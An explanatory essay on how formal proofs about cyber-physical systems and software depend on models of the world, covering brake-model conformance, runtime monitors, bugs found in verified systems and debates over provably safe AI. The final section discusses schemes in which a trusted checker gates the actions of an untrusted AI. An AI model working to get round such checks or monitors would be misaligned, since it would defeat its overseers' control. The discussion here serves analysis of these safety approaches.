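In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tried the procedure on a real car brake mounted on a test bench. In each of eight tests, the brake slowed a rotating mass from the equivalent of 100 km/h, and instruments recorded pressure and braking torque for 1.5 seconds. The team varied the brake's temperature and how they had worn it in, sprayed water on it in two tests, and let it corrode for several days before another.

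No single prediction fitted all of these conditions. When the team fitted one ordinary model to six of the tests together, its mean squared error for pressure was 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to one test each. So they added a deviation to each of the model's six adjustable terms and used an optimisation program to set the ranges. The program widened the ranges for how fast the pressure builds up, the pressure reading and the torque reading. The resulting sets contained all six recordings and also the two tests not used in the fitting. Those two tests were new combinations of conditions that had each occurred separately in the other six.

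The other three ranges were zero, including both for friction, although the team call friction a primary source of uncertainty. This is partly because the model estimates friction anew from the first readings of each stop. But it also shows that the program looks for the smallest sets that cover the data, whatever physically caused the deviations. Torque is proportional to pressure times friction, so the same friction error causes a larger torque error at higher pressure, but the allowance on the torque reading is fixed. All eight tests used the same pressure command, 54 bar, and the allowance might be too small at a higher pressure.

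The team then doubled one of the gains in the software that controls the brake pressure, kept the same brake disc and pads, and recorded a ninth stop. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the recording fell outside the old model's sets. The team ran an update that widened the range for pressure build-up from 1.30 to 1.71 and the range for the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73, in the model's units. The new sets contain the ninth stop by construction, so it cannot be used to test them.

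Until engineers have measurements from the changed system, they can only add a margin by judgement, and Lützow, Urbano and colleagues say clearly that this carries no statistical guarantee. Krentsel and colleagues conclude more generally that models become outdated as software and hardware change. They recommend that engineers write down the important assumptions, monitor them and track which version of the system they apply to.

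### How many recordings are enough

If the ranges contain d numbers and the data contain n runs, a new run stays inside the sets with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

provided that the new run and the recorded ones are exchangeable, as in conformal prediction. The reason is fairly intuitive. At most d runs hold the smallest sets in place, in the sense that removing one of them would let the sets shrink. Add the new run to the others and recompute the sets for all n + 1. The new run can have been outside the old sets only if it is one of the d runs that hold the new ones in place. Since it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, the chance of this is at most d/(n + 1). With a single range, the formula gives n/(n + 1), the same figure that conformal prediction gives when the bound is the largest of n errors.

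For the brake model, with six ranges and six stops, the guarantee is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The model did better than that on the two unseen tests, but two tests are too few to show much. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that eight stops are only enough to demonstrate the method, and that a useful guarantee needs many more, with varied braking commands. A guarantee of 99% would take 599 stops.

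Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also give a stronger bound that holds for nearly every set of data instead of on average. For their pendulum, which has five ranges, 500 recorded runs guarantee 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. They checked the bound at 99% confidence in 2,400 simulated trials, and it failed in 5, where the theory allows up to 24. The bound appears to hold, at least when new runs come from the same simulator as the old ones.

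They applied the same method to recordings from an industrial robot arm, the KUKA KR300. The team smoothed the recorded angles, speeds and motor torques, kept ten samples per second and cut the recordings into windows of five steps. The guarantee therefore covers only half-second stretches of smoothed measurements, on movements like those in the data. They point out that when sensors are noisy, all guarantees apply to the measured values, not the true ones.

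That last point is harmless for a robot arm, whose joint sensors are very accurate, but crucial for a camera. If engineers test a model against the camera's own position estimates, they learn only whether the estimates fit the model. To test whether the aircraft's actual motion fits, they need a separate measurement of its position.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Recordings can only show that the model fitted in the past, but a running system can also check whether it fits now. The proof covers the current run as long as the model allows the motion observed so far. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents this check as the way to apply a proof about a model to a real machine.

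*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for deriving such a check from the proved model. The method produces a monitor, a small program that compares successive sensor readings and raises an alarm if the change between them is inconsistent with the model. The paper explains the method using the example of a water tank.

The tank's level is x and must stay between 0 and a maximum, m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level and chooses a flow f, which is positive if water enters and negative if it drains. The model permits any flow with

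−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing even if the flow continues for the full ε seconds. After the choice, the level changes at the rate f until the controller acts again. A theorem prover can use this description to prove that the level always stays between 0 and m.

Mitsch and Platzer then derive the monitor as follows:

1. They write down the question the monitor has to answer: is there at least one run of the model that leads from the previous reading to the new one? The safety proof was about all runs, but here a single run is enough, because it explains what the sensors saw.
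2. The theorem prover reduces this to one pass through the control cycle. It replaces the free choice of flow with the flow the controller actually chose, and replaces the differential equation for the level with its solution, x + f t, where t is the time since the last choice.
3. Only arithmetic is left. If x⁺ is the new level, the conditions are −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, and neither level is negative.
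4. Every step of the derivation is itself a proof, so whenever these conditions hold for two successive readings, the model allows the change between them, and the safety proof applies to it.

The computationally demanding reasoning is done once, beforehand, so the running system only has to put numbers into a few inequalities. Suppose the tank's maximum level is 10, the controller acts every second and the level is now 9.6. The flow may then be at most 0.4. If the controller chooses 0.3, the level a second later should be 9.9. A reading of 9.7 triggers the alarm, even though it is below the maximum, because the model does not account for the missing water. An exact check would also trigger the alarm at 9.91, so a practical monitor needs some tolerance.

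Monitoring the requirement itself would raise an alarm too late, because the tank has already overflowed once the level exceeds the maximum. Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three monitors. The model monitor applies the check above to the last step. The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces any that the model does not permit with a safe one. The prediction monitor calculates whether the command would still be safe if the real tank departed from the model by a certain amount before the next check.

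That "certain amount" is an assumption about the world, and Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible without it. No monitor can protect a tank that could burst at any moment. Engineers still have to match the model to the world, but the problem is much smaller because they now have to bound how far reality can depart from the model within one control cycle instead of over the whole life of the system.

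The wet road shows how much depends on that bound. At full braking, the model predicts that the car loses 0.40 m/s every 50 ms, but the wet road permits only 0.20 m/s. With a good speed measurement, a monitor would detect the difference almost immediately. By then the car has 25 m left and needs 50, and it is already braking fully, which is the obvious emergency action. Braking gently at a greater distance would not have revealed the problem, because both the wet road and a dry one permit braking at 3 m/s². To be useful, the prediction monitor would have to allow for 4 m/s² from the start and make the car brake at 52 m, the same margin the conservative model needed.

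### When sensors are only approximately right

The first version of ModelPlex treats sensor readings as exact. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends it to sensors with errors of up to a known amount, Δ. The extended monitor checks whether the model can connect possible true values, one within Δ of each reading.

A monitor that compares only pairs of readings can miss a slow drift. In the paper's example, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft, which the model assumes flies at constant speed. The true speed is 0.5 and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. When the speed starts to drift in the simulation, the pairwise monitor accepts the change for two time steps, until a single jump exceeds 0.2. In general, such a monitor may let the true value change by up to 2Δ(n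 + 1) over n steps, where Δ is the maximum sensor error.

Their remedy is to track which true values are still possible. Suppose the first two readings are 0.55 and 0.45. The first allows speeds from 0.45 to 0.65 and the second from 0.35 to 0.55, so only speeds from 0.45 to 0.55 fit both. A third reading of 0.60 narrows this to between 0.50 and 0.55. If the fourth is 0.68, it allows only speeds from 0.58 upwards, so no constant speed fits all four. The monitor raises the alarm, although the last two readings differ by only 0.08. It needs to store only the two ends of the remaining interval, not the old readings.

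The guarantee also requires a controller that acts safely for every true value consistent with the sensor readings. In simulations of the water tank with an imperfect level sensor, 94% of the steps the monitor accepted fit the model, compared with 100% for a train controller. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly.

All of this depends on Δ. Mitsch and Platzer assume that sensors never exceed their stated error, and in a footnote they leave faulty sensors to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect and correct bad readings. The assumption is mild for a level gauge or a speedometer, but for a neural network that estimates position from images it is a perception contract, and whether the network satisfies that contract is in doubt.

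### Monitors that share the camera's error

A monitor that estimates the state from the same camera as the controller can miss the error it is supposed to catch. The drone that Di Placido and colleagues describe hit the wall while its estimate still showed a safe distance, so a monitor using that estimate would not have raised an alarm.

Checking that successive estimates are physically consistent helps detect some errors. For example, a car cannot get 15 m closer to an obstacle in a twentieth of a second, so the check can catch a single absurd estimate. It cannot catch a constant error, because if every position estimate is 3 m too large, the 3 m cancels out and the difference between two estimates is exactly right.

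The strip of tape on the runway is worse still. Suppose it runs at an angle of 2° to the centreline and the network mistakes it for the centreline. The network then outputs the aircraft's distance and angle from the tape, perhaps very accurately, and the aircraft steers onto the tape and follows it. Every estimate agrees with the equations of motion, because those equations hold equally well when distance and angle are measured from the tape. Even a monitor that uses the whole history detects no error. The aircraft moves sideways at 5 × sin 2°, or 0.17 m/s, and if the tape is long enough, it reaches the edge of the runway after about a minute.

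An independent measurement would reveal this. A compass accurate to 1° could show that the aircraft is not pointing along the runway, whose direction is on every airport chart. A satellite receiver accurate to 3 m would be too crude to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, but it could trigger an alarm well before the aircraft reached the edge at 10 m. The independent sensor can be much less precise than the camera because it only has to detect large errors. The aircraft also has a good emergency action, which is to stop.

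How much the second sensor adds depends on whether the two fail together. If each misses a dangerous situation once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, both miss it once in a million. But if the same heavy rain causes half of each sensor's failures, both fail at least once in 2,000 runs, or 500 times as often. Engineers who rely on a second sensor therefore have to find out what causes both to fail, and they can only learn that from records of the sensors running together in bad conditions.

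## What went wrong in systems that had been proved correct

Software offers the best evidence of how often a proof's assumptions turn out to be false. An engineer can usually reproduce a program's failure, trace it to a line of code, and find out whether the fault was in something proved or something assumed.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages and must give consistent answers even when some of them crash. Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, keep identical copies of a service on several machines. The third, Chapar, stores data on several machines with a looser rule about the order in which users see changes.

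Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran a program that disturbed the network and the disks. They also checked whether bugs found in one verified system, or in well-known unverified ones, occurred in the other verified systems. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the machines use to reach agreement, which are the hardest part to get right. They found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol.

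| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi crashed when a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program could never fail |

The shim layer is the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system. The proof relies on a description of what this layer does, which is part of the proof's environment model. Chapar's description was wrong about the network. Its algorithm relies on every message arriving, but the program sent messages by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. A lost message could leave a server permanently without an update, and a duplicated one could overwrite a new value with an old one.

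Verdi's developers made similar mistakes about disks. Every 1,000 events, the program saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between those two operations destroyed the data.

The specification bugs did not harm the running systems, but they weakened what the proofs guaranteed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that stops IronFleet from carrying out the same request twice, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover duplicates, so it is debatable whether this counts as a bug.

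One of the shim-layer bugs complicates the claim that the proved code was faultless. When a Verdi server had been offline for more than 500,000 requests, another server ran out of stack memory while listing what the first had missed, and crashed. The function that made the list came from verified code, and its logic was right, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The study examined only three prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. They contrast the verified protocols with those of mature unverified systems, which had many bugs. On a mailing list about system safety, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that the fair comparison is with systems developed with the same resources but other techniques. He is right that the study cannot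 show that proof was the best use of the money. But eight months of searching for protocol errors without finding one is good evidence that the proofs worked as intended.

The bugs were also concentrated in small interfaces, typically a few hundred lines of code. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these interfaces that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

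### A compiler under random testing

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program behave wrongly, and the cause can be hard to find because it isn't in the source code. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the instructions it produces do what the source program specifies.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code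 at least once.

CompCert also had wrong-code bugs at first, but they were in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Testing found no bugs in its middle stage, which rearranges programs to run faster, although every other compiler tested had bugs there. After the developers fixed the early bugs, about six years of processor time spent on testing revealed no more wrong-code errors.

Another CompCert fault came from its model of the processor. To reserve memory for a function, CompCert produced a PowerPC instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it cannot go below −32,768. The formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the proof allowed an instruction that the chip does not have. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into bits, was outside the proof. It rejected the instruction, so no wrong code ran.

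### The kernel and the processor underneath it

In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues published a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 kernel do what the specification requires. They also listed their assumptions: that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct, and that the kernel properly managed the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data.

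Later work removed some items from this list. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the compiled code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler, although the proof still depends on a description of the processor.

Another proof from 2013 showed that seL4 can prevent one program from learning another's data through anything the kernel stores, but it explicitly left out timing. A program can learn something about another by measuring how long its own memory accesses take, because the other program's activity affects what is in the cache.

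Cock, Ge, Murray and Heiser measured timing leaks on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014), using 2,000 hours of observations on several processors. Defences that worked well on older chips worked less well on newer ones, whose timing was less predictable. The kernel's proof was the same throughout, but the hardware had changed in a way that the proof's model did not describe.

In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploit how modern processors execute instructions early. A processor predicts which instructions it will need, executes them and discards the results if the prediction was wrong, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache. With Meltdown, an ordinary program on many Intel processors could use those traces to read the kernel's memory. The developers of seL4 added an option that makes most of that memory inaccessible while ordinary programs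 run.

None of this refuted a theorem about seL4, because the model of the processor includes neither caches that leak information nor speculative execution. Someone who relied on the kernel to keep a password secret could still have had it leak. But according to the published list of assumptions, the proofs relied on the hardware and did not cover timing, so a careful reader would have known where to look for trouble.

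### Proofs for 123 libraries in a few weeks

Until recently, proofs like these took experts years, so few programs had them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

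Google's OSS-Fuzz project tests open-source libraries by feeding them random data through small test programs and watching for crashes. For 239 of these programs, Anthropic and Theorem turned the test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof checker Rocq checked them.

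OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When Claude repaired a library before proving the theorem, the theorem is about the repaired version.

The guarantee covers only the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have bugs elsewhere. It also does not require the output to be right, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. For one program, the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows the published standard.

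The environment model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, the behaviour of Linux, and a RISC-V processor. Most computers and phones use other processor designs, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the theorem does not automatically apply to the copy of the library on a typical laptop. The repairs to the source code still help there. The proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct, because they are about compiled code.

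In another example of an AI-written proof, a group of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in the language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program to look for remaining errors. In about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory error in the verified code.

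Two faults lay outside the part of lean-zip that had been proved correct. One was in the code that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory and stop. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was close to the largest number the machine can represent, the sum wrapped around to a very small number, and the program then wrote far more data than the reserved space could hold.

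The clean result for the verified code is partly due to Lean itself, which protects ordinary programs against most memory errors even when nobody has proved anything about them. The two faults are clearer evidence, because both occurred just outside what the proofs covered.

### What cheap proofs leave to be checked

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries come to about 180 million lines, which nobody will read. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that nobody needs to, because the small program that checks a proof rejects any invalid step, even if the AI that wrote the proof is prone to making things up. This is a good argument for trusting the proofs, but it does not extend to their assumptions.

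In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report that in Google DeepMind's work on the messaging protocol Signal, about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. People have to trust only one line for every 250 that the computer checks, but the lines they have to trust include the definition of "secure" and the description of what the chip does.

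Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that work remaining valuable, but the faults described above support their conclusion. Some of these assumptions need physical evidence. For example, Krentsel and colleagues note that a proof that data survive a crash may assume that a storage device saves data permanently when told to. An engineer has to test this on the particular device by cutting the power and checking whether the data remain.

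Producing proofs quickly can help with this indirectly. When a measurement shows that an assumption is false, an engineer can correct the model and have a new proof in days instead of years. For a camera-guided car, engineers could redo the proof whenever somebody retrained the network or measured a more slippery road, but they would still have to take those measurements.

### Advice to pilots

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The system advises the pilot to climb or descend, for example at 1,500 feet per minute or more, when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses the advice from a very large table of scores computed in advance.

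Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined an early version of the system in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). For each kind of advice, they worked out the positions and speeds from which following it avoids a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. They used a theorem prover to prove these regions safe, then compared them with the table, rather than trying to prove the whole table safe. In some situations the table gave advice that the theorem did not support, which the developers could then investigate.

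The theorem assumes that the pilot starts to follow the advice within a set delay, typically five seconds, and changes the vertical speed with at least a set acceleration, typically a quarter of gravity. It also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed and that the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed. The model has no sensors and treats positions and speeds as known.

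A calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same height, 12 seconds before they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the system advises one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot responds after five seconds. The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate, gaining 39 feet, and then climbs steadily for the remaining 3.9 seconds. It ends up 136 feet above the intruder, which satisfies the requirement.

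| What differs from the model | Vertical separation after 12 seconds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 136 feet |
| The pilot responds after 8 seconds | 61 feet |
| The intruder climbs at 600 feet per minute | 16 feet |

The real system has safeguards that this calculation leaves out. It re-evaluates its advice every second, and when two aircraft both carry such a system, the systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

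The assumption that pilots follow the advice has failed before. In July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the first crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. A proof that the advice was safe if followed would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the collision.

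The assumption about sensors is easier to repair. Some transponders, the devices that report an aircraft's altitude, give it only in steps of 100 feet, so rounding alone can make it wrong by up to 50 feet. That could reduce the 136 feet in the example to 86. But an engineer can allow for this error by making the safe regions smaller. ACAS X already uses several possible states, weighted by their probability, when it looks up its advice.

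### Why cameras may do worse

In the software studies, most faults were in the assumptions and interfaces, and very few were in the proved parts. A camera-guided vehicle whose steering has been proved correct is likely to have more faults, because its assumptions are harder to get right.

The makers of networks and disks document what can go wrong. For example, a message sent by UDP may go missing, arrive twice or arrive out of order. Chapar's developers overlooked these well-known problems, but the tool that Fonseca and colleagues built could produce each of them on purpose. There is no such list for a runway, so a tester has to think of a possible problem, such as a strip of tape on the surface, before testing for it.

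Testing a real aircraft also takes much longer. Claude's 105 million runs against lean-zip took less than a day. The same number of 20-second taxi runs would take one aircraft about 67 years. A simulator would be faster, but it would again raise the question of whether it resembles the runway.

A camera-based system also relies on its assumptions more often. In the distributed systems, a few hundred lines of unverified code surrounded a large verified core, and many of the bugs appeared only after a crash, a lost message or a long absence. With a camera, every steering command depends on the sensor model, so an error in how that model treats low sun affects every image on a clear winter morning.

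Operators also tend to notice software faults. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made a server crash or hang. But a perception error may not show up in the vehicle's own log, because the log contains the same wrong estimates.

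## Whether the objection defeats provable-safety programmes for AI

Some researchers hope to prove that powerful AI systems of every kind are safe, not just camera-guided vehicles. Their proofs would also be about models of the world, so the objection applies in principle. How much it matters depends on what the researchers promise to prove and on how hard the relevant part of the world is to describe.

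### Acting only with a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest proposal. The proposal relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A 300-line program can check proofs from nearly all of mathematics. People could therefore let an untrusted AI design an action and write a proof that the action is safe, as long as a trusted device checks the proof before the action is taken.

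Tegmark and Omohundro would put such devices wherever an AI could do serious damage. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, graphics processors would run only certified programs, and without a proof of safety the DNA synthesizer would not start and the drones would not take off.

They expected AI to become good enough at writing proofs to make this practical, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries suggest they were right. But a proof about the DNA machine also needs a formal description of the machine, and perhaps of the virus and the people it might infect.

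Advocates of provable safety argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". This is true in mathematics, where no AI will ever find two even numbers with an odd sum. But a proof about a physical device shows only that something is impossible in a model of the device and its surroundings. For example, a proof that a safe opens only for someone with the code doesn't rule out drilling it open if the model leaves out drills.

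They also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may find.

But the theorem implies only that the property fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, which may not be the real world. Suppose the axioms allow a car's brakes to decelerate it at anything from 3 to 8 m/s². It is then impossible to prove that the car always stops within 60 m from 20 m/s, because at 3 m/s² it needs 66.7 m. If the real brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s², the car always stops within 33.3 m, and an AI has no flaw to exploit. The argument does work for a finite computer that the axioms describe exactly, because only one possible machine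 then satisfies them.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia, describes a broader family of approaches. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For the taxiing aircraft, the world model would be the environment model, the specification that p stays within 10 m, and the verifier the program that computes reachable sets.

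The evidence may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation. This is a more modest promise than Tegmark and Omohundro's.

The definition of "guaranteed safe" also includes the containment condition, which requires the world model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification. A system with a relevant gap in its world model is therefore not guaranteed safe, and nobody can prove that a particular system qualifies.

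Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | What it might be for the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Tests on a collection of runway pictures |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The GAN that generates runway images |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | A program that proposes causes of what the camera sees |
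| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A list of objects and conditions that airfield engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Optics and mechanics derived from physical law |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The steering command never exceeds 10°, whatever the image" |

Level 5 avoids the objection completely, because a statement that is true in every possible world does not depend on an accurate model of this one. But as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, without a world model one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs. People usually care about outcomes, and proving that a steering command stays within a limit does not prove that the aircraft will stay on the runway.

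At level 4, "sound" means that the simpler model allows everything the underlying physics allows. A proof of this relates two models, so we still need observations to establish whether the physics is right and what is in the scene, such as tape on the tarmac.

### How much model error they concede

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time, and that people may be unable to build an accurate model by hand for an AI that deals with human users, the economy or an ecosystem. They doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate.

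They also show how to allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, then the real system should meet the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. With ε = 0.001 and 20 steps a second, the guaranteed probability of no errors in 50 seconds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. To guarantee 99% over an hour, ε would have to be about 1 in 7 million. Even if every step counted as an independent test, 95% confidence in a rate that low would take about 21 million error-free steps, or 300 hours of driving. The formula is right, but ε depends on the world and has to be measured.

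Defenders of the approach suggest proving safety only over short periods and then checking again. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for 100 steps is 90%. But ten such periods in a row reduce it to 37%, unless engineers use the checks between periods to find and correct errors in the model.

Verifying short periods is more useful when the system can hand over to a simple backup controller, because the verifier then has to show only that the backup can recover after the next few steps. Recovery is possible for an aircraft on a runway, which can stop, but not for an AI that has published instructions for a weapon, because it cannot take them back.

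### The objection at full scale

Doubts about provable safety are older than these proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revised their theories. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), Omohundro asked colleagues which points needed clarifying. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied that one can only prove things about a formal model. Since all models are wrong to some extent, he found it unclear what the "guarantee" guaranteed.

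In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing program, made the same complaint about the plan to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers asked directly which harms people fear and why those harms would or would not occur.

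Moving a problem can be worthwhile if it makes the problem smaller, as replacing a model of images with a perception contract does. The critics' more serious claim is that the problem remains enormous for the gravest dangers. These involve living bodies and human minds, which nobody can model accurately or measure in enough detail to start a simulation. In 2022, a leading whole-cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a stripped-down bacterium, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024, scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

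Given these figures, nobody will soon simulate a person exactly, but a proof may still be possible because a conservative model can leave most quantities unspecified. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI therefore want over-approximations, plus checks during operation that switch to a backup when observations fall outside what the model allows.

Some critics reply that over-approximations of the systems that matter would be either false or too wide to prove anything useful. This is a prediction about what researchers can build, and one has to judge it case by case. The critics add that nobody would need to plan for run-time checks if the guarantee were real. This is unfair, because a conditional guarantee is more useful when somebody is checking its condition.

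Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. This counts against proving things about the AI itself. It has less force against the proposals above, in which a separate checker examines the AI's output. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the AI may remain uninterpretable.

### The case of the DNA machine

DNA synthesis is the standard test case. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and a proof from first principles would also need quantum chemistry.

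In later discussion, defenders proposed a much narrower proof. A committee of experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing outside the list. This is practical because the software can compare a requested sequence with the list letter by letter. The model then has to describe the machine and any attempts to tamper with it, but not the human body. The committee would be responsible for judging whether the approved sequences are harmless.

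Defenders have also suggested a more ambitious over-approximation. A virus has to enter a cell to infect someone, so one could check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, the virus cannot infect a human. Because the method is conservative, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It would also need binding predictions that never miss a dangerous pair, and it would not cover DNA that does harm in other ways, such as by producing a toxin.

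The whitelist seems the best answer to the objection, because it changes the requirement from "harmless" to "on the list", which software can check. But it works only where people can approve things in advance. There is no such list of safe sentences for a chatbot or safe scenes for a car, and even defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI say open-ended conversation is a poor fit for the method.

### "Every approach rests on assumptions"

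Dalrymple and colleagues reply to their critics that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a requirement, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

The first part of this reply is right, and it rebuts anyone who uses the objection to argue for testing alone, because a test also supports a claim about the future only if future conditions resemble the tested ones. The second part goes too far, because some methods require much less knowledge than others. The conformal bounds on perception error, for instance, require no description of the camera or the scene, only the assumption that new runs resemble the recorded ones. If every method makes assumptions, that is a reason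 to use several methods with different assumptions, which is hard to reconcile with Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that theirs is the only path.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world can be modelled well enough for those plans to work, so people should be able to model it too. But a plan needs only one course of action that succeeds, and the planner can correct mistakes on the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course of action the AI might take. The AI's success would therefore be weak evidence that people could build a model complete enough for a safety proof.

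### Does known physics supply the model?

Omohundro and others have answered the objection by pointing out that the Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, agrees with every experiment under everyday conditions. Accelerators have tested the Standard Model up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly think that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and would also require that the system never leave those domains. This is a good answer to Goertzel, because a revision of physics that matters only near black holes would not affect a proof about a DNA machine.

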